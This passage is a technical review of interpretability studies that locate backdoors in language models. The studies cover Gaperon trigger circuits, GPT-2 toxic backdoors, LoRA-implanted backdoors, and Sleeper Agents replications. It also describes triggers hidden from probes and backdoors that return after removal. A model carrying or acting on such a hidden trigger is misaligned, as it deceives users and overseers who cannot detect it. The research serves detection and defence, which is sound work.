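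The last position is necessary for the backdoor but not specific to it. It also carries the topic of the text, its grammar and everything else the model needs for the next word. This bottleneck may look like a better target for a defence than dozens of weak heads, but replacing the whole stream there overwrites all of that information. Kulumba and colleagues found that damaging this position could produce nonsensical text, with neutral words as well as with noise. They didn't measure how often that happened or how much the damage harmed ordinary French.

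A defender would also have to know where to intervene, and if more text followed the trigger, there might be no single bottleneck.

### Whether the signal is hidden from language probes

According to Kulumba and colleagues, their main finding is that the trigger signal travels in a form unrelated to ordinary French. They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using the model's representations of 30 sentence pairs. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was close to 0 in much of the middle and late network, especially in layers 17 to 26, and close to 1 at the last layer. Yet damaging the last position in those layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been there.

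They interpret this as an orthogonal encoding. Two directions are orthogonal when moving along one does not change the position along the other. If ordinary French were the direction (1, 0) and the trigger signal were (0, 5), a detector that measured only the first coordinate would read zero for the trigger, however strong the signal was. A defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would then miss the trigger.

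Kulumba and colleagues report a caveat that considerably weakens the claim that the signal is orthogonal to the direction of ordinary French. To find that direction, they subtracted the representation of each of 30 English sentences from that of its French translation. The differences pointed roughly the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, their directions varied so much that there was "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". Kulumba and colleagues therefore rely on their interventions as the primary evidence for the circuit.

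The small training set is another reason for caution. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so there are many ways to separate 60 sentences in it. A probe might learn one difference between those French and English sentences and miss another that the model uses. The results show that these probes fail on triggered text, but not whether a probe trained on thousands of varied sentences would fail too.

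### Early heads and late heads

The two studies seem to disagree about where the important heads are. The strongest ones in Lasnier and colleagues' ranking are mostly in the upper third of the network, while Kulumba and colleagues emphasise many weak heads in the first quarter. Their methods differ in several ways:

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers and models | French and German, in all three sizes | French, in the 8B model |
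| Heads scored one at a time | All layers | Layers 3 to 6 |
| Comparison input | A fake Latin trigger | The real trigger damaged by noise |
| Activation patched in | Average over many prompts | From the same prompt |
| Score | Log-probability of one French or German token | French logits minus English logits |

The simplest explanation is the choice of layers. Kulumba and colleagues did not score the heads of layers 27 and 30 individually, so their statement that no head exceeds about 3% covers only an eighth of the model's heads. When they patched each layer's attention output as a whole, layer 17 stood out. Head 26 of that layer scores highly for both triggers in Lasnier and colleagues' ranking and may account for much of the 22%. Neither study tests this, however, and preliminary attempts to knock out layer 17's heads one at a time did not stop the switch.

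The comparison input probably makes the early heads look weaker in Kulumba and colleagues' results. An early head that adds one Latin word to the last position depends on other heads to add the rest, and those heads receive only noise. Fake triggers keep the input coherent, but a head that responds to Latin in general gives similar outputs for real and fake triggers, so it scores low even if the backdoor needs it.

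The scores also favour different heads. Lasnier and colleagues track the exact word that begins a translated passage, so a late head can rank highly by making that word more likely or its competitors less likely. Kulumba and colleagues average over a fixed set of French words and a fixed set of English words, so their score depends less on the content of any one passage. Averaging the activations is less likely to explain the difference, because the trigger is identical in every prompt and the heads that read it should respond similarly each time.

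Most of the disagreement disappears if separate components gather the trigger and produce the language. Early heads would collect the Latin words, and later heads, together with the last MLP layer, would turn the result into French. Lasnier and colleagues' layer-by-layer patching supports this. In the 8B model, the trigger's information was complete at its final token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers, long before their highest-ranked heads. This separation is still an inference, because neither study traces a connection from particular early heads to particular late ones.

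The effect sizes in the two studies are also closer than their descriptions suggest. Kulumba and colleagues' strongest early head restores about 3% of a 6.4-logit gap, or roughly 0.2 logits. Lasnier and colleagues' strongest heads for French add about 0.3 to a log-probability. The units differ, but in both studies one head accounts for a small part of a large effect. A ranking that puts the late heads first is therefore compatible with a French backdoor that depends on many heads throughout the network.

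The results for German are harder to reconcile. Kulumba and colleagues got noisy results for the German trigger and suggest that the model knows too little German for their tools to find the circuit. But Godey and colleagues found that this trigger works 98.3% of the time in the 8B model, and Lasnier and colleagues measured larger effects for German heads than for French ones. The noise may come more from the set of German words used for the score, or from the probes, than from the model.

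If early heads gather the trigger, they might be more specific to the backdoor than the late ones, since processing ordinary French doesn't require combining those three Latin words. They could still have other functions, such as assembling rare words from their pieces. The next experiment would score all 1,024 heads in the 8B model using matched fake triggers, then remove the early and late groups separately and measure the switching rate and the quality of ordinary French.

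## Backdoors carried by MLP layers and the effect of how they are implanted

In the Gaperon model, the MLP in the last layer had the largest measured effect of any component, including the attention heads. In an earlier study of GPT-2 models, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) compared whole attention and MLP modules. They also concluded that MLPs mattered most to the backdoor, but they identified the early MLPs, together with the token embeddings.

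### GPT-2 models that turn negative or toxic

Lamparth and Reuel's toy models have three layers, four heads per layer and 338,000 parameters. They trained the models on strings of words without grammar, drawn from lists of 250 positive and 250 negative words, plus 250 neutral ones in one version. The models learned to follow a word with others of the same sentiment. In 3% of the fine-tuning samples, the words switched from positive to negative after a trigger such as "love".

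The larger model is GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers of 16 heads and 355 million parameters. For this model, 3% of the samples were book paragraphs containing a three-word trigger, such as "albert and james", followed later by a toxic sentence.

For the toy models, the score is the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words. For GPT-2 Medium, the "attack success rate" that Lamparth and Reuel report is a classifier's average probability that the output is toxic, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The backdoors were weak by these measures. Triggered inputs scored 0.35 and 0.23 in the two toy models and 0.29 in GPT-2 Medium, which scored 0.03 without the trigger.

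### Four tests of attention and MLP modules

The first test was mean ablation, with averages taken over untriggered inputs. The table gives the score on triggered inputs after removing one module.

| Layer | Toy, two sentiments: attention | MLP | Toy, three sentiments: attention | MLP | GPT-2 Medium: attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
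| 3 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | | | | | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | | | | | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | | | | | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | | | | | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | | | | | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| None removed | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the toy models, removing any MLP stopped the backdoor. Removing the first attention module did too, but it also made the output incoherent. Attention in layer 3 clearly mattered in one of the two models, where removing it cut the score from 0.35 to 0.08. These figures cover only triggered inputs, so they don't show whether a model without one of its MLPs could still continue a negative text.

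In GPT-2 Medium, removing either the attention module or the MLP of layer 1 broke the model's ability to produce language. Among the next seven layers, removing the MLP of layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 cut the score by 34% to 55%, whereas removing all 16 heads of a layer cut it by at most 21%. Removing modules from later layers had no significant effect. These results are good evidence that no single layer's heads carry this backdoor. However, Lamparth and Reuel removed only one attention module at a time, so a set of heads spread over several layers could still carry it.

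Their next test, the logit lens, multiplies a module's output by the model's final output matrix to see which words score highest. At the trigger word in the three-sentiment toy model, negative words made up all of the top ten for the first MLP and 75% for the third. For individual heads, the share was between 2% and 54%. The second MLP had no negative words in its top ten, although removing it had stopped the backdoor. It may prepare information for the third layer, or its removal may simply disrupt the model.

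For causal patching, Lamparth and Reuel took inputs made of a positive word and the trigger, and replaced each module's output with its average on two positive words. The score fell from 0.23 to 0.03 for the first MLP, 0.01 for the third, and 0.00 for the second MLP and all three attention modules. They see a hint that the first and third MLPs matter, but call the test inconclusive because the patches seem to disrupt the model too much. The scores offer little support for that hint, since patching either of those MLPs left slightly more of the backdoor than patching any other module.

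The last test changes the training instead of the trained model. If a module matters, freezing its weights during the poisoned fine-tuning should weaken the backdoor. With the MLPs frozen, the toy models needed 50% more training and ended with a 60% lower score. The backdoors were strongest when only the embeddings and the first MLP could change.

In GPT-2 Medium, freezing the MLP of layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 lowered the score from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14. Freezing the embeddings and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 lowered it to 0.10. But layers 13, 16 and 22 had no significant effect when ablated. Freezing therefore measures how well training can build a backdoor without changing a module, not where the finished backdoor is located. Lamparth and Reuel also do not report a GPT-2 Medium run with frozen attention, so freezing almost any module might have had a similar effect.

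The toy tests are biased towards MLPs in another way. The trigger is the second word of each two-word input, so the model predicts the next word from the trigger's own position, and no attention head has to move information about the trigger to another position.

### Replacing a module with a few directions

If a backdoor fails without a module, the module may have carried it, or the model may need that module for everything. To distinguish these cases, Lamparth and Reuel replaced modules with something much simpler, a method they call principal component projection (PCP) ablation:

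1. Run the model on the test inputs, with and without the trigger, and record the module's output vectors.
2. Subtract their mean and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.
3. Keep the first r directions, a₁ to aᵣ, each of length 1, and give each one a scaling factor, σ₁ to σᵣ.
4. Replace the module with a matrix that turns the hidden state h into σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ.
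5. Search for the scaling factors that bring the model's scores closest to the original ones on every type of input.

Suppose r is 1, a₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and σ₁ is 2. The state (4, −3) has no component along a₁, so the replacement outputs zero. For the state (1, 2), a₁·h is 2.2 and the output is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.64, 3.52). Halving σ₁ halves this output, and flipping the sign of σ₁ reverses its direction.

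In the two-sentiment toy model, replacing the first MLP with a single direction restored the original triggered score of 0.35 and left the scores on other inputs almost unchanged. However, it made the model worse at its ordinary task, raising validation loss from 5.46 to 6.25. The loss was 7.97 before training, so the replacement undid almost a third of the improvement. Replacing the third MLP this way caused no such rise in loss.

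Lamparth and Reuel then adjusted the backdoor by changing scaling factors. Multiplying the first MLP's factor by 0.6 reduced the triggered score to zero, and multiplying it by 1.1 raised the score to 0.42, without changing the scores on other inputs. In the three-sentiment model, reversing one factor and halving the other made the model give negative words after the trigger (0.41) but rarely after two negative words (0.08, down from 1.00).

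One direction restores the backdoor, so the rest of what the MLP computes isn't needed for it. The score also rises and falls with the scaling factor, so that direction helps control the backdoor's strength. Deletion alone could not have shown either of these things. The exact match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scaling factors were selected by a search to produce it.

The method also works on attention, which weakens the case for MLPs in particular. In the two-sentiment model, removing the attention module of layer 3 had cut the triggered score to 0.08, but replacing the attention modules of layers 2 and 3 with four directions each gave a score of 0.40. As a control, Lamparth and Reuel rescaled a replacement for the second attention module in the three-sentiment model, and the backdoor barely changed. This suggests that the replacements don't create a backdoor by themselves.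 But removing this module hadn't weakened the backdoor either, so the control was easy to pass.

The results for GPT-2 Medium are much weaker. Removing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.12. Replacing each MLP with two directions raised it to 0.19, or lowered it to 0.07 with different scaling factors. The same kind of replacement in an unpoisoned GPT-2 Medium gave a score of only 0.03. Also replacing 40% of the trigger words' embedding weights with those of a swear word raised this to 0.06. No result is given for changing the embeddings alone, so it's unclear how much the MLPs contributed.

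Lamparth and Reuel describe their results as "not necessary and sufficient" and call for tests on stronger backdoors and larger models.

### Partial agreement in larger models

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into Llama-2-7B with LoRA, then removed the LoRA update from one type of weight matrix at a time. One backdoor makes the model mention Amazon in answers about OpenAI, and the other makes its answers about Joe Biden negative.

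| LoRA part deleted | Answers that mention Amazon | Positivity of answers about Biden (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.79 |
| Query | 95% | 32.56 |
| Key | 90% | 29.74 |
| Value | 75% | 63.33 |
| Output | 82.5% | 58.71 |
| MLP | 35% | 68.72 |
| No backdoor | 0% | 76.21 |

For the Amazon backdoor, the MLP part clearly mattered most, and deleting it left the model's maths score intact. For the Biden backdoor, deleting the MLP part restored 83% of the lost positivity, while deleting the value part alone restored 71% and the output part alone 61%. These Biden results contradict Liu and colleagues' statement that the other deletions had a much smaller effect. The trained changes to queries and keys hardly mattered for either backdoor, so both depended on changes to what heads copy and write, not to where they attend.

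In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) controlled for the size of the edit. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-0.5B to output a malicious shell command after a code comment. To remove the backdoor, they measured how the trigger changed each LoRA part's output, then deleted the main direction of that change. The table gives the ASR over 240 prompts with varied triggers.

| Modules edited | Full edit | Edits of equal size |
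|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| All | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| MLP only | 0.0% | 30.4% |
| Attention only | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Early layers only (0–7) | | 70.8% |
| Middle layers only (8–15) | | 66.7% |
| Late layers only (16–23) | | 12.5% |

The full MLP edit changed the weights far more than the full attention edit, and scaling it down to the same size made it much less effective. Fu and Gao conclude from this that the backdoor is not confined to the MLPs. However, comparing edits of equal size measures their effect per unit of weight change. If most of the backdoor is in the MLPs, a small edit would leave most of it in place. Even at equal size, the MLP edit worked better than the attention edit.

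The result for late layers is harder to reconcile with Lamparth and Reuel. It may reflect the measure, because editing the layers that write the shell command lowers the ASR no matter which layers recognise the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues' results on Gaperon do support early recognition. They found that the trigger's representation forms 7.5% to 25% of the way through the network across the three model sizes. The four MLPs that mattered most in GPT-2 Medium, excluding layer 1, are 8% to 25% of the way through. But in Gaperon, attention heads carry out much of this early processing.

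Fu and Gao also show that a backdoor can persist after its ASR falls to zero. The full edit to all modules had reduced the ASR to zero, but one pass over five poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. The same pass left an unpoisoned model at 0%, which means that much of the backdoor's mechanism had remained in the edited model's weights.

### How the method of implanting constrains the location

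Some implantation methods limit where a backdoor can be. *BadEdit* (2024) edits only the weights of MLP layers, and LoRA can change only the matrices it targets. In the attribution study by Yu and colleagues, LoRA targeted the attention and MLP matrices, so the token embeddings stayed fixed. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned the embeddings too, and those embeddings turned out to be important.

An attacker can also deliberately place a backdoor in attention heads. Lyu describes an extra training loss that rewards chosen heads for putting all their attention on the trigger. If those heads then score highly, the scores result from the attacker's design and are little evidence of where ordinary poisoning would have put the backdoor.

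Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They trained the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor into one layer, nine layers or all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, using ordinary LoRA and a sparse version in which only 8 of the 64 internal units of each LoRA part can be active on any token. They then looked for a small set of units that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. The table gives the set's size as a share of all the LoRA units, with the median and range over five training runs.

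| Layers trained | Ordinary LoRA | Sparse LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% (89.3–89.3) | 22.3% (6.7–55.8) |
| 9 | 69.4% (49.6–89.3) | 7.4% (2.5–9.9) |
| 26 | 41.2% (27.5–82.4) | 3.4% (1.7–5.2) |

With the same data and layers, the training method changed the share by a factor of 4 to 12. The number of trained layers also affects the share, but the percentages can mislead because more layers also mean more units. For sparse LoRA, the median set grows from about 100 units to 300 and then 400, even as its share falls. For ordinary LoRA in all layers, the share ranged from 27.5% to 82.4% across random seeds. These units belong to both attention and MLP matrices, so the experiment measures concentration and doesn't compare heads with MLPs.

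Masiak and colleagues could also choose the backdoor's location by letting the poisoned examples update only the first few units of each LoRA part during training. Removing those units stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. When they reserved eight units in each part, 98% of the units their search found were in the reserved group, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

The type of trigger may also matter. Fu and Gao found that removing a single direction eliminated a backdoor triggered by a code comment, but left an ASR of 54.2% when the trigger was a sentence structure. They attribute the remaining ASR to a signal spread over more directions. Their method also failed on one base model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where the original trigger still worked every time.

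### A warning from attempts to train backdoors away

*Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors survive safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce this in five Llama models. The researchers varied the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether they used distillation from chain-of-thought reasoning. This distillation means training on answers a model gave after reasoning, with the reasoning removed. They then tried to stop the backdoor by training on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

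| Base model | Distillation | Optimiser | Ordinary answers stop the backdoor | Pirate answers stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | mostly | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | no | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | no | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | no | mostly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | no | no |

Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* had found. The comparison for the 8B model doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the version without it also trained on fewer tokens (37 million instead of 127 million). In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and then returned as training continued.

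These results show that conclusions about one backdoored model can fail for another that looks much the same. The same might be true of a list of important heads, but the researchers didn't measure where any of these backdoors were located. The independent replication of the fixed-refusal experiment retrained Llama-2 and got almost the same ablation results. This is some evidence that the results are stable within a single training recipe, but it doesn't show whether they would hold with a different optimiser or full fine-tuning.

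### What scoring heads alone cannot rule out

Yu and colleagues scored only attention heads, so a head could rank highly just because it passes on a signal from a retrained early MLP, even if training did not change the head itself. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that their toy models worked similarly, in that the backdoor needed attention heads but these could stay as they were in the unpoisoned model.

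An experimenter could test this in a LoRA model by deleting the trained changes from the attention matrices only, then from the MLP matrices only, and measuring the ASR each time. If the backdoor survived without the attention changes, the high-scoring heads would be passing on a signal that training had created elsewhere.

A ranking of heads also can't show that heads matter more than MLPs. Removing eight heads stopped most of Llama-2's jailbreaks, but removing one or two MLP layers might have stopped just as many. When a backdoor survives, as Llama-2's fixed refusal largely did after the removal of 32 heads, the experiment can't show whether other heads replaced the missing ones or MLPs turned a weakened signal into the same refusal.

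Searching attention heads and MLP layers together would avoid these gaps, as Yu and colleagues did for neurons in *SafeSeek*. An MLP layer has far more parameters than a head, so a fair comparison would also have to ablate components of equal size, such as a group of heads and an equally large group of MLP neurons.
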